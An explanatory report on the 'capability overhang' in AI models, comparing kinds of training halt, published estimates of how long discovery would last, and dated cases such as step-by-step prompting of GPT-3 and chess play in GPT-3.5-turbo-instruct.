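# How much is left to discover in existing AI models if the training of new ones stops

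## What would be left to discover if training stopped?

A capability overhang is the gap between what an artificial intelligence (AI) model could do if people drew the best out of it and what people know it can do. The gap exists because a company that releases a model has tried it on only a small part of what users will ask. Users keep finding new abilities, uses and faults for as long as they work with the model. Usually a stronger model arrives within months and the search starts over. If companies stopped training stronger models (a "halt" in this report), the search would continue with the models already in use. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that publishes on AI risk, said in a 2026 podcast episode that people would keep using ChatGPT or Claude exactly as before, businesses could keep finding uses for them, and researchers could keep studying them.

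The question became practical in 2026, when two leading AI companies delayed training new models. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September and that Anthropic had put off its next model until at least January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called an outright stop infeasible and undesirable but argued for a slower pace. Either a stop or a slowdown would leave people working with existing models for longer.

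### How a model is made and used

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Training sets the strengths of these connections, which are called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, divides training into two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

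The second stage, post-training, refines the model. Most of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalizes it for bad ones. The company then deploys the model, and its weights don't change until someone trains it again.

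A prompt is the input a user gives the model, such as a question, a photograph or a hundred pages of instructions. Inference compute is the computation the model spends on its answer, and developers can increase it by letting the model write out long chains of intermediate steps first. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task. In daily use, it is easy to confuse the model with the software around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that OpenAI built from several models, a chat window, web access and other parts. OpenAI can alter what users get by changing those other parts, without changing any model's weights.

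No one writes down a list of abilities at any point in this process. The network learns patterns from its examples, and the developers find out what it can do by testing it. Success on one task is a poor guide to success on another, because these systems' abilities are uneven, or "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues call them. As of early 2026, leading systems had answered International Mathematical Olympiad questions at gold-medal level but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

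There are also far too many tasks to try. Combining 200 kinds of document, 50 languages and 100 things a person might want done with a text gives a million tasks, even before anyone varies the wording of the request. Models that can also take in images have many more.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, gave an early statement of the idea in March 2023, days after OpenAI announced GPT-4. The new model accepted images and could take in much longer texts than its predecessor. In *Import AI 321*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2023) argued that these additions and the jump in ability had left GPT-4, like GPT-3 before it, with a capability overhang, meaning abilities that nobody had yet discovered. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners had any idea how far the model's abilities reached, and that this was "something that we'll get to collectively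 discover in the coming years". He concluded that nobody knew the full range of misuses and harms either.

This was Clark's judgement and was not based on any measurement. He also switched between applications and abilities, saying that the applications visible that month were the "comparatively dumb ones" and that the smart capabilities would emerge later. The two are different, because a person can know what a model is able to do without knowing how to use it.

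### Four kinds of undiscovered thing

Suppose a company releases a model that can transcribe printed text from photographs. The model can also read seventeenth-century handwriting well, but nobody has tried it. This is an **unnoticed capability**, which someone could discover just by asking the model to read the handwriting, without changing its weights or building new software.

A retired teacher then photographs some old family letters, gets a good transcript and posts it online. The ability is now public knowledge, but nobody has thought of using it on parish registers, the books in which churches recorded baptisms, marriages and burials, and the only record of many ordinary people. The model's ability to read registers is an **unapplied capability**, one that is known in general but not yet connected with a particular job. Making the connection takes someone who knows the job. An archivist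 knows, as a machine-learning engineer probably doesn't, that registers follow set formulas and that family historians badly want an index of the names in them.

One county archive does make the connection and puts a searchable index online. Hundreds of other archives could copy it and have not, because they lack scans of their registers, or money, or a person with a free month. That is an **unspread use**. The archives have plenty of work to do, but the idea itself is no longer waiting for anyone to have it. (Adoption can throw up discoveries on the way, of course. An archive in Wales may learn something about Welsh names that the first archive had no occasion to notice.)

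The model has had a fault all along. It writes a plausible surname where the ink has faded instead of marking a gap, and the invented name looks just like a correct one on the screen. This is an **unnoticed limitation** until somebody compares enough entries with the original pages. Unlike the other three, it does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. When an ability goes unnoticed, people only miss the benefit they might have had, but every archive that adopts the model adds people who never existed to its index. Discovering the fault also reduces what people thought they had found, since the index is still good enough for browsing but becomes doubtful as proof of descent.

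Writers on AI often use "overhang" to mean several of these things. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses it for the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. The company measured the gap by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while working towards an answer. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. Among paying users active each month on the company's enterprise product, 19% had never used the data-analysis tool and 12% had never used search.

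Those measurements mostly capture uses that some people have found but that have not spread. OpenAI made them by comparing light users with heavy users. This method cannot detect an ability that nobody has noticed, because such an ability has no heavy users. Token counts also don't show whether the heavy users were doing anything new or doing familiar things more often.

A second document from the same month, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), defines the overhang by the value that most people, businesses and countries fail to capture. It adds that finding new uses takes a community of people exploring the tools, which is a point about unapplied capabilities. So "the overhang is large" may mean that offices are slow to change their habits, or that models have abilities no one has seen. During a halt, much of the first gap could close as offices adapt, without anyone discovering anything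 new in the models.

### Three kinds of halt

What remains to be found also depends on what exactly stops. In a **weight freeze**, people can change only prompts, scaffolds and inference compute, not the weights of any model. In a **new-model halt**, developers pretrain no new models but continue to fine-tune existing ones. In a **scale halt**, developers may still build new models at existing sizes, but they stop doing pretraining runs larger than past ones.

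| What people may still do | Weight freeze | New-model halt | Scale halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write new prompts, build scaffolds, spend more inference compute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune existing models | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pretrain new models no larger than existing ones | No | No | Yes |
| Pretrain larger models | No | No | No |

The handwriting model might read English registers well but fail on German ones in Kurrent, an old cursive script in which several letters look nearly alike. Under a weight freeze, an archivist could still try several things. She could add a chart of the letter forms and some transcribed lines to the prompt. She could have the model read each page five times and keep the readings that match, or ask a programmer for a scaffold that checks each surname against a list of families known in the parish. If the model cannot tell the letters apart with any help of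 this kind, she will get no further with it.

Under a new-model halt, she could also fine-tune the model on 20,000 lines that her colleagues have transcribed by hand, and the failure might well disappear. Training it on examples that reward marking a gap could also reduce the number of surnames it invents. Under a weight freeze, she could only try to catch those surnames with instructions and checks.

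Under a scale halt, a developer could train a new model of the same size with many more manuscripts in its pretraining data. That model would probably read Kurrent without any help from her. It would also have abilities and faults that nobody had noticed yet, so part of the search would begin again. The three halts therefore differ in how much there is to find, as well as in how fast people find it. Under a weight freeze, the set of models is fixed, although new tools and new jobs can still lead to new uses for them, while under a scale halt developers can keep adding new models to explore.

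The line between a weight freeze and a new-model halt matters more because fine-tuning can be very cheap. In the same issue of his newsletter, Clark described Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made from Facebook's LLaMA model. They spent about $500 generating sample instructions and answers with an OpenAI model, and about $100 on the fine-tuning. In a blind comparison with that OpenAI model, Alpaca's answer won 90 times and lost 89. Bengio and colleagues describe a later case, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its V3 model on reasoning that its R1 model had generated. This reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting V3's pretraining.

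In both cases the fine-tuned model was imitating another model, and Clark suspected that this was why Alpaca did so well. Cheap fine-tuning can spread an ability this way from one model to another. After a halt, people would care most about the best existing model, which would have no better model to imitate, and neither case shows how far fine-tuning could improve it.

Fine-tuning also makes it hard to tell whether an ability was found or added. A hundred dollars' worth of computation cannot have taught English to Alpaca, so most of what Alpaca could do must have come from LLaMA's pretraining, and the fine-tuning brought it out. The archivist's case is harder, because the model may have learned new letter shapes from the 20,000 lines. As a rough guide, the less training a model needed before an ability appeared, the stronger the grounds for believing that the ability was already there.

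A scale halt would close only one route to stronger models. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) observed that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that progress comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to longer reasoning at the time of use. He cited growing evidence that the older approach might be reaching its limits. That now looks too strong, because a year later Bengio and colleagues found that more computation in pretraining was still improving models. But they also found the shift he described, with gains coming increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

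Another weakness of a ceiling on computing power is that better training methods would let developers train stronger models without larger runs. 80,000 Hours compared this to rationing a car's fuel while engineers are free to build a more efficient engine. In the years after a scale halt, a good deal of what people discovered would be the abilities of new models, and it would be hard to tell how much came from the overhang that existed when the halt began. A weight freeze would give a much clearer answer, but Anthropic's delay, which put off a pretraining run, was closer to a brief scale halt.

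Some people want a stop that covers all three. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for pausing all AI research and development as soon as possible. Such a pause might also stop work on scaffolds and prompting methods, depending on how its drafters defined research. If it did, the archivist in Leipzig could still write her own prompts, but fewer people would be looking for better ways to write them.

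## How long do people say the discovery would last?

Few people have estimated how long the discovery would last, and most of them say "years". The only number given twice is ten years, both times by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who studies how people use AI. None of them has explained how they arrived at a figure. Most were estimating how long AI would keep disrupting work, which could be much longer or shorter than the time people spend finding new uses for it.

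### The estimates

Mollick first gave his figure in a video that NAB Amplify, a trade site for broadcasters, wrote up in mid-2024. He described four possible futures and thought the least likely was that today's AI is the best anyone will ever use. He argued that even if work on the core language models stopped at once, there would be "another 10 years" of making them work better with tools and with industry. In a year-end interview with Knowledge at Wharton (2025), the school's own publication, he compared AI with quantum computers, which are still experimental. He said AI development could stop that day and there would be "10 years of disruption as we figure stuff out".

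On 9 December 2024, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *I can now run a GPT-4 class model on my laptop* that if all progress stopped, the models he had saved on a USB drive would keep him "busy and productive for years". He had just got Meta's Llama 3.3 to run on a laptop almost two years old. Chris Krycho quoted this in *Implications of Plateauing LLMs* and added that even if larger models brought no more gains, the implications of the existing ones would take years to work out in detail.

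Nisan Stiennon, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote in January 2026 that if people stopped improving models, current changes would gradually transform the world "over the course of years", as smartphones and the internet did. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode gives no figure, only the judgement that people have "barely scratched the surface" of today's models.

The shortest estimate came from two Anthropic researchers, Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025. Bricken said that even if AI progress stalled completely, AI would take over office work within five years, and Douglas agreed. Patel (2025) replied in an essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear.

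None of these people said which kind of halt they meant, so the last column of the table infers it from their wording.

| Who | When | How long | What they were estimating | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mollick, in NAB Amplify | Mid-2024 | 10 years | Making models work with tools and industry, and the disruption this causes | Core model development: a weight freeze or a new-model halt |
| Willison | December 2024 | "Years" | One person's productive work | All progress: closest to a weight freeze |
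| Krycho | After Willison's post | "Years" | Working out the implications of existing models | Gains from larger models: closest to a scale halt |
| Bricken and Douglas, on Patel's podcast | 2025 | Within 5 years | Automation of office work | New algorithms only, while training goes on |
| Patel | June 2025 | No duration; under 25% of jobs | Office jobs lost | AI progress: kind unclear |
| Mollick, in Knowledge at Wharton | End of 2025 | 10 years | Disruption while people "figure stuff out" | AI development: kind unclear |
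| Stiennon | January 2026 | "Years" | Spread of changes already under way | Work on improving models: closest to a weight freeze |
| 80,000 Hours | 2026 | No duration | How much use remains untapped | Building anything more powerful: at least a scale halt |

### Why Mollick's ten years did not shrink

Mollick said ten years in mid-2024 and ten again at the end of 2025, when a countdown from his first estimate would have left about eight and a half. The two estimates are consistent, because each time he was imagining a halt that began on the day he spoke, and no halt had happened. But repeating the same number leaves it unclear what the ten years measure.

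Perhaps the ten years start again with each new model. After a halt in mid-2024, people would have had until 2034 to work on GPT-4 and its rivals. After a halt at the end of 2025, they would have had until 2035 to work on better models, which had abilities of their own to find. Mollick thought the models had improved. He told Knowledge at Wharton that only about 2.5% of a group of expert forecasters had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that models from both Google and OpenAI then did so. If this reading is right, the ten years might never begin to run out under a scale halt, since developers could go on releasing new models of the same size.

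This reading doesn't easily explain why the number stayed the same. In the 2024 video, Mollick said AI capability doubles every five to nine months. He gave no measure of capability, but at that rate the models would have become four to twelve times as capable in the eighteen months between his two statements. More capable models might hold more to discover and so take longer to work through. They might also need less help from surrounding software and speed up the search themselves. The two effects could cancel out and leave the estimate at exactly ten years, but that would be quite a coincidence.

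The simpler explanation is that people use ten years as a round figure for "a long time". Someone who thinks in decades will say ten years whether their best estimate is eight or thirteen, so a difference of eighteen months is lost in rounding. People also say ten years when answering other questions about AI. In the same essay, Stiennon expects AI to outperform any human at most economically important tasks sometime in the next ten years. The Dwarkesh Podcast titled its October 2025 interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy "AGI is still a decade away". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do almost any mental work a person can.

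It is also possible that Mollick was thinking of how long organisations take to reorganise around any major technology. He compares AI with steam power and electrification, and he said in 2025 that organisations would have to rethink their processes to use it well. If that takes ten years with any model, he could repeat the figure after every release and be right each time. It would then be an estimate of how fast organisations change, and we could learn little from it about how much is left to find in the models.

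His two remarks don't show which of these he meant. He made both in passing to support another point, so the round figure seems most likely. A better question at the end of 2025 would have been how many years of discovery remained in GPT-4 alone. If he meant a countdown to a fixed date, he should have answered about eight and a half.

### Five years for office work

Bricken and Douglas could give a shorter figure because they imagined that training would continue. They assumed that researchers would invent no better algorithms, but that companies would still collect data on how people do each office job and train models on it, one task at a time if necessary. Douglas argued that the salaries paid for office work are so large that gathering the data would be "trivially worthwhile".

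When Patel asked how this would work, Douglas described pretraining a model on recordings of workers' screens, then using reinforcement learning to reward results that are easy to judge, such as whether a website stays up and whether people like it. Training on that scale might well take larger runs than any so far, so the five-year figure doesn't apply to a weight freeze, a new-model halt or a scale halt. Much of the resulting ability would also be new, as with the letter shapes the archivist may have taught her model.

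Patel also asked whether longer tasks would slow training, since a model has to finish a task before it learns whether it succeeded. Bricken accepted that harder tasks need more training but thought models could practise the difficult parts separately. Douglas added that some fields have their own limits, such as how fast cells grow in biology, but neither he nor Bricken changed the estimate.

The five years may have come from a forecast that assumed ordinary progress. Douglas had made that forecast a few minutes earlier, saying that an AI able to step into a white-collar job was "very likely in two" years and almost certain in five. Bricken referred back to it when he gave five years for the case where progress stops. A stall would presumably slow automation, but neither of them explained why the limit should stay the same.

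Patel objected that more data would not fix the main problem. In his essay, he said he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast by tidying transcripts, choosing clips to post and drafting passages with him. He rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and learning what his audience liked, whereas a model loses whatever it has picked up about his preferences when the session ends. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes, which would not teach anyone to play, however good the notes were.

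Patel gave no date for his figure, so it is a ceiling on how many jobs would be lost, however long people had to adapt. His figure is also for jobs, while Bricken was talking about tasks. A firm could hand half its tasks to AI and keep most of its staff, and Patel expected AI to take over many tasks. The two sides still disagree, but by less than "all of it" and "under a quarter" suggest. Patel was also writing about the models of mid-2025, such as Claude 4 Opus. A halt in late 2026 would leave people with stronger models, so his 25% doesn't necessarily apply to them.

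In a comment under the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt shared Patel's doubt that office work would be automated on a massive scale without further progress. But he thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that the obstacle was that nobody offered this as an easy-to-use feature. If Greenblatt is right, somebody could still build that feature under a new-model halt, and Patel might get an AI editor that learns his taste. Under a weight freeze, which rules out fine-tuning, he would still have to rely on written instructions.

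The disagreement also affects Mollick's estimate of ten years. Patel doesn't think that stodgy managers explain why large companies have changed so little. A chapter heading in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* calls the idea of slow economic spread "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. If the models are the obstacle, companies could spend ten years reorganising around them and find fewer uses for them than Mollick expects. None of these durations settles the separate dispute over how much unused ability a fixed model has.

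### Disruption and discovery

Only two of the remarks, Krycho's and Mollick's from 2025, are about working out what the models are good for, and Mollick's "figure stuff out" could mean finding new uses or just getting used to the old ones. Stiennon wrote about "current changes" spreading, which means somebody has already made the discovery. His comparison with smartphones and the internet has another weakness, since both kept improving while they spread.

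Disruption can easily last longer than discovery. If one county archive used a model to index its parish registers and the others took ten years to do the same, people who index registers by hand would face ten years of disruption from a single discovery. But family historians might also go on finding small uses for the same model for thirty years without affecting anyone's job. At most, an estimate of how long disruption lasts limits how long large discoveries could continue. If the disruption ended after ten years, people must have found the uses that caused it before then.

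Being productive with a model also doesn't necessarily mean discovering anything about it. Willison could write small web applications with Llama 3.3 every day and learn nothing new about the model. In practice, he found something out almost at once. He asked it for a letter to the mayor of Half Moon Bay, a town in California, proposing "cosy boxes" for the harbour's pelicans. It addressed the letter to Deborah Penrose, whose single year as mayor had ended in December 2017. Willison took this as a hint of surprisingly detailed knowledge, but it was also an error, because she was no longer mayor in 2024. He had found an ability and a fault in the same line while testing something else. The phrase "busy and productive for years" doesn't indicate how often such discoveries would happen or how soon they would stop.

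### Where the numbers came from

None of the estimates comes with a method. A simple method would be to count the new uses people found for an old model each year after its release and see how quickly the count fell, but nobody in the table did this. Mollick and Stiennon pointed to earlier technologies but didn't work out a duration from them. Douglas's comparison of data costs with salaries gives companies a reason to automate, but it is as consistent with three years or eight as with five. Patel's hundred hours are evidence of what the models couldn't do for him, but they don't support 25% over 10% or 40%.

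The eight estimates in the table are also less independent than they look. Two are Mollick's, Krycho was responding to Willison, and Patel was arguing with Bricken and Douglas. Each row records what one or two people, or one organisation, said, and none reports a survey or a forecasting tournament. Most of the claims could not be scored as forecasts, because nobody described what the end of the period would look like. "Years" could mean three or thirty, and even Mollick's ten years would be hard to check in 2035, since he never said what should have stopped happening by then.

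## What did people find in earlier models after their release?

Some models had large abilities that few people, if any, had noticed at release, and users later found them without changing the weights. In the best-documented case, this took either about a month or nineteen months, depending on whose discovery counts. In another, it took less than a day. None of the cases with firm dates took longer than two years. That is weak evidence that nothing is left to find after two years, because most people stop working on a model once a better one is out.

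### Step-by-step answers from GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in mid-2020, failed at most simple multiplications when users asked for the answer directly. In July 2020, some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, found that the model could reach the right answer by continuing a scene they had written in which a character solved the problem one step at a time. *NN Inner Monologue*, a page on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, credits the discovery to these players and to early users of OpenAI's programming interface.

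The trick works because a language model writes one piece of text at a time and can store intermediate results only in what it has already written. If it has to answer at once, it must do the whole calculation in one go. Writing out the steps turns a hard problem into several easy ones, and a small improvement on each step makes a large difference overall. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of solving a five-step problem from about 59% (0.9 to the fifth power) to about 95%.

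The early reports were anecdotes, and other people could not always repeat them. One user got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by having it name the steps and then running a separate copy of the model for each step. A reader who pasted in the same opening question got an answer that didn't lead to a solution.

In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google measured the effect in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight worked examples, each with its reasoning written out, into the prompt before a new question. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models. To test whether the extra computation alone explained the gain, they had the model write a row of dots before answering, and it did no better than usual. It also did no better when it gave its reasoning after the answer, so to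 benefit it had to write the intermediate steps in words first.

In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the worked examples were unnecessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model wrote out its reasoning. They then used a second prompt to get the final answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

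Those figures are for text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3 on MultiArith, which lets readers separate the effect of the prompt from that of the fine-tuning.

| Model and prompt | Answering directly | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3, no examples | 3.3% | 19.0% |
| Original GPT-3, eight examples | 8.1% | 44.3% |
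| text-davinci-002, no examples | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| text-davinci-002, eight examples | 33.8% | 93.0% |

The second row is the best evidence in this case that a fixed model can have a large hidden ability. The model dated from 2020 and both prompts contained eight examples. Only the written-out reasoning differed, yet accuracy rose more than fivefold. Fine-tuning added a good deal more, so the jump from 3.3% to 93.0% greatly overstates what better prompting alone could do for the 2020 model.

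### Whose discovery counts?

*Chain-of-thought reasoning*, one of Andy Matuschak's notes, puts the lag between the GPT-3 paper and the paper by Wei and colleagues at nineteen months. Matuschak concluded that it may be impossible to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before release. If we credit the game players with the discovery, the lag was only about a month.

Both dates are reasonable, but for different questions. The players had shown that GPT-3 could do more arithmetic than its makers reported, and GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed this widely, but academic groups still had to rediscover the trick, and most people who could have used it had never heard of it. Similarly, an archivist who never sees the retired teacher's transcript will have to find out for herself that the model can read old handwriting. For estimating how long discovery would continue after a halt, the later date is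 often more useful, because it marks when people knew roughly how well the method worked and on which tasks.

More searching would not have produced the same gain in every older model. Wei and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting helped only in models with around 100 billion parameters (roughly, weights). GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has 1.5 billion in its largest version, and its accuracy on MultiArith fell from 3.2% to 2.2% with the added sentence. Another prompt might have done better, since, as Branwen writes, "sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence".

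Part of the trick's value depended on further training. By 2023, according to *NN Inner Monologue*, developers were routinely training new models on step-by-step reasoning that models had written. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the specially trained "large reasoning models" that were still new in 2024, and reports that one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. Under a weight freeze, people could have used the new prompts on GPT-3 but could not have trained any model to reason this way by default. Under a new-model halt, they could have tried to fine-tune GPT-3 to do so.

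### Chess in a text model

On 18 September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model for writing English text. The same day, Slatton (2023) posted that it could play chess at an Elo rating of about 1800, which is better than roughly four in five players on Lichess, a large chess website.

Users had the model play chess by giving it the written record of a game to continue. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) describes a prompt that began with the names and ratings of two champions, followed by the moves so far in standard notation. The model then predicted the next move as a continuation of the text. Carlini connected it to Lichess so that other people could play against it, and it made no illegal moves in the first few thousand. Another user had it play 150 games against the chess program Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and found that 99.7% of its roughly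 8,000 moves were legal.

Slatton had already looked for this ability in GPT-4 without success. He had expected a bot of about 1000 Elo and had tried long instructions, descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning, but the bot lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. When GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct succeeded, he concluded that training a model for chat spoils its chess, and that GPT-4 could probably play at 1800 too if people could use the version from before its chat training. If he was right, his earlier prompts had also been unsuitable. Step-by-step reasoning, which had greatly improved models' arithmetic, did not help here, and another user advised staying close to a bare list of moves.

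If he was right about GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, the lag was about six months rather than a few hours. The public was using the model during that time but had access only to a version that hid the ability.

OpenAI may already have known what users discovered in September. A user in the same thread pointed out that someone had added a chess test to the company's public collection of evaluations six months earlier. Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) quoted an OpenAI paper from December 2023, which reported that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in this notation, and only games by players rated 1800 or higher. Whoever chose those games presumably expected the model to learn some chess.

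Carlini also found limits within the same week. He took puzzles from real Lichess games and gave the model either the moves that had led to the position or a legal but absurd sequence that ended in the same position. After the absurd sequence, it solved only about half as many. A normal chess program would have done equally well both times. Carlini could not tell whether the absurd moves had led the model to predict the play of weak players or had made it lose track of the board.

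People kept searching for at least another year. In November 2024, Willison's site described new experiments with chess prompts. Adding just three examples to the prompt greatly improved the model's play, and having the model repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one also helped.

### Systems that outsiders built

More recent finds often depend on extra computation and on the software around the model, called a scaffold, which take more work than adding a sentence to the prompt. Goemans, Altman and colleagues argued in *Position* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, that performance depends heavily on finding the best scaffold, which a developer may not do before release. One of their examples is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small Chinese model from August 2025. Before the end of that year, researchers had brought it level with larger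 reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by using inference compute in a new way.

They also cite 2025 work by Poetiq, one of the outside teams that have built systems on existing models to solve the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver must work out a rule from a few coloured grids. In February 2026 another outsider, Johan Land, scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 with his own system.

That score measures the models and Land's software together. To work out how much the software added, one would have to subtract what the same models scored without it and allow for any extra computation. Researchers sometimes express such an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more training computation would have achieved the same. The score also covers only one kind of puzzle, and a scaffold that is excellent at coloured grids may not help at all with parish registers.

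Outsiders find harmful uses as well. Goemans and colleagues describe a complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the autumn of 2025. They think developers will find it harder to anticipate such scaffolds as models improve, because a better model gives outsiders more to build on.

Some discoveries in older models require no additional software. In February 2026, a writer for Understanding AI gave 143 words of a recent article to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model that had gone through pretraining but not post-training. The model correctly named the article's author, although the article could not have been in its training data (*The many masks LLMs wear*). This is one anecdote, and other people may well have noticed the ability earlier.

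### BERT and ResNet-50

Researchers studied two older networks for much longer: ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015, and BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They were still publishing work on both many years later, but most of the improvement in scores came from training new weights. Researchers made ResNet-50 noticeably more accurate by training the same design from scratch with better methods. Others found that BERT's design did much better with longer training on more text.

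A scale halt would allow both improvements, but a weight freeze or a new-model halt would allow neither. Researchers also studied BERT's original weights closely, often to learn how the model worked internally, such as which layers carried information about grammar. People did use BERT for many tasks, but they usually fine-tuned it for each one. Its long use is therefore better evidence of what people could do under a new-model halt or a scale halt than of what remains to be discovered in weights that nobody may change.

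### The dated cases

| Model and release | What people found | When | Lag | Weights changed? | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, mid-2020 | Arithmetic through a step-by-step dialogue | July 2020 | About a month | No | Anecdotes only |
| GPT-3, mid-2020 | Reasoning from worked examples | January 2022 | 19 months | No | 8.1% to 44.3% on MultiArith |
| text-davinci-002, after June 2021 | "Let's think step by step" | May 2022 | Under a year | No | 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith |
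| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, 18 September 2023 | Chess | 18 September 2023 | Under a day | No | About 1800 Elo, with no earlier figure |
| Llama 3.1 405B base, 2024 | Naming an author from 143 words | February 2026 | Over a year | No | One anecdote |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, August 2025 | Reasoning with more inference compute | By the end of 2025 | Under five months | No | Level with o3-mini |

The short lags could mean that people find most of what is in a model within a year or two, or that they stop looking by then. The table does not show which explanation is right, but there is good reason to think the second is at least partly right.

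### Why finds after many years are missing

People lose interest in a model quickly. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities for longer than any other model, and most of its successors have led for far less time. When a better model comes out, developers rebuild their products around it and researchers want results on it. Anyone who works on the old model for a third year is likely to find few others doing the same and few people reading the results.

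Suppose a model has 100 abilities that people would eventually find if they kept looking, and the lags follow an exponential distribution with an average of three years. Under this distribution, an ability nobody has found yet is just as likely to turn up next month whether it has been hidden for a week or for five years. The share that people find within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average lag. For one year, that is 1 − e^(−1/3), or about 28%. If everyone moves to a new model after a year, the other 72 or so abilities will never be recorded.

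Averaging the observed lags gives a badly misleading estimate of the true average, *m*. Among finds made within *t* years of a model's release, the average lag is *m* − *t*/(e^(*t*/*m*) − 1). With a one-year window, this average is almost the same whatever *m* is.

| True average lag | Share found in the first year | Average lag among those finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 63% | 5.0 months |
| 3 years | 28% | 5.7 months |
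| 10 years | 10% | 5.9 months |

Someone who looked only at first-year discoveries would conclude in all three cases that discoveries take about five or six months. The share in the middle column would clearly distinguish the cases, but calculating it requires knowing how many abilities there were to begin with.

A two-year window is better, but if finds take three years on average, it would still catch only 49% of them. The exponential assumption may also be too optimistic. Some abilities are easy to stumble on and others require an unusual combination of skills, so the early finds are probably the easy ones. The rest would then take longer than the formula predicts, and a short window would miss even more of the total waiting time.

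People sometimes go back and test older models. Kojima and colleagues tested the original GPT-3 almost two years after its release, and the table includes its gain from step-by-step prompting only because they did. More often, people discover an ability in a newer model, never check whether the older one had it, and count the lag from the newer model's release. If a historian in 2027 found that a recently released model could date a manuscript from its spelling, she would probably record a lag of a few months, even if GPT-4 could have done it in 2023.

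When people move to a new model, they can also lose something unusual that the old one did well. Chessdom, a chess news site, reported that OpenAI's o3 won a text-only chess contest between AI models in August 2025 with an estimated human rating of 1686. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed the leaders of two AI chess rankings in April 2026 at 1810 and 1869. These ratings use different scales from each other and from the 1800 rating from 2023, so we can't tell from them which model was strongest. But they suggest that for a couple of years, some much newer models were not clearly better at chess than one that most people had long since stopped using.

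### Failed searches and flattering comparisons

The record is also biased in the opposite direction. If someone finds a remarkable ability in a five-year-old model, other people will write about it, but if two hundred people each spend a month on the same model and find nothing, most of them will never mention it. A reader who sees only the successes will overestimate how much people are likely to find in another month of searching.

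Unusually, Slatton published his failure to get good chess from GPT-4, remarking that "negative results are still interesting". He changed his mind after a day with a different version of the model and a shorter prompt, which shows how hard a negative result is to interpret. Counting failed searches would make the record fairer, but some of them would have failed because people looked in the wrong place.

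The size of a reported gain can also mislead, especially when the starting score is artificially low. Kojima and colleagues reported that step-by-step prompting raised accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 12.7% to 54.8%. Random guessing would get about half of such questions right, so the 12.7% seems to reflect trouble getting an answer in the expected form more than a lack of knowledge. When they reworded the request for the final answer, the score was 54.3% without step-by-step reasoning and 52.3% with it, which turned the 42-point gain into a 2-point loss. On a task about tracking coin flips, the same change cut the gain from about 79 points to 34.

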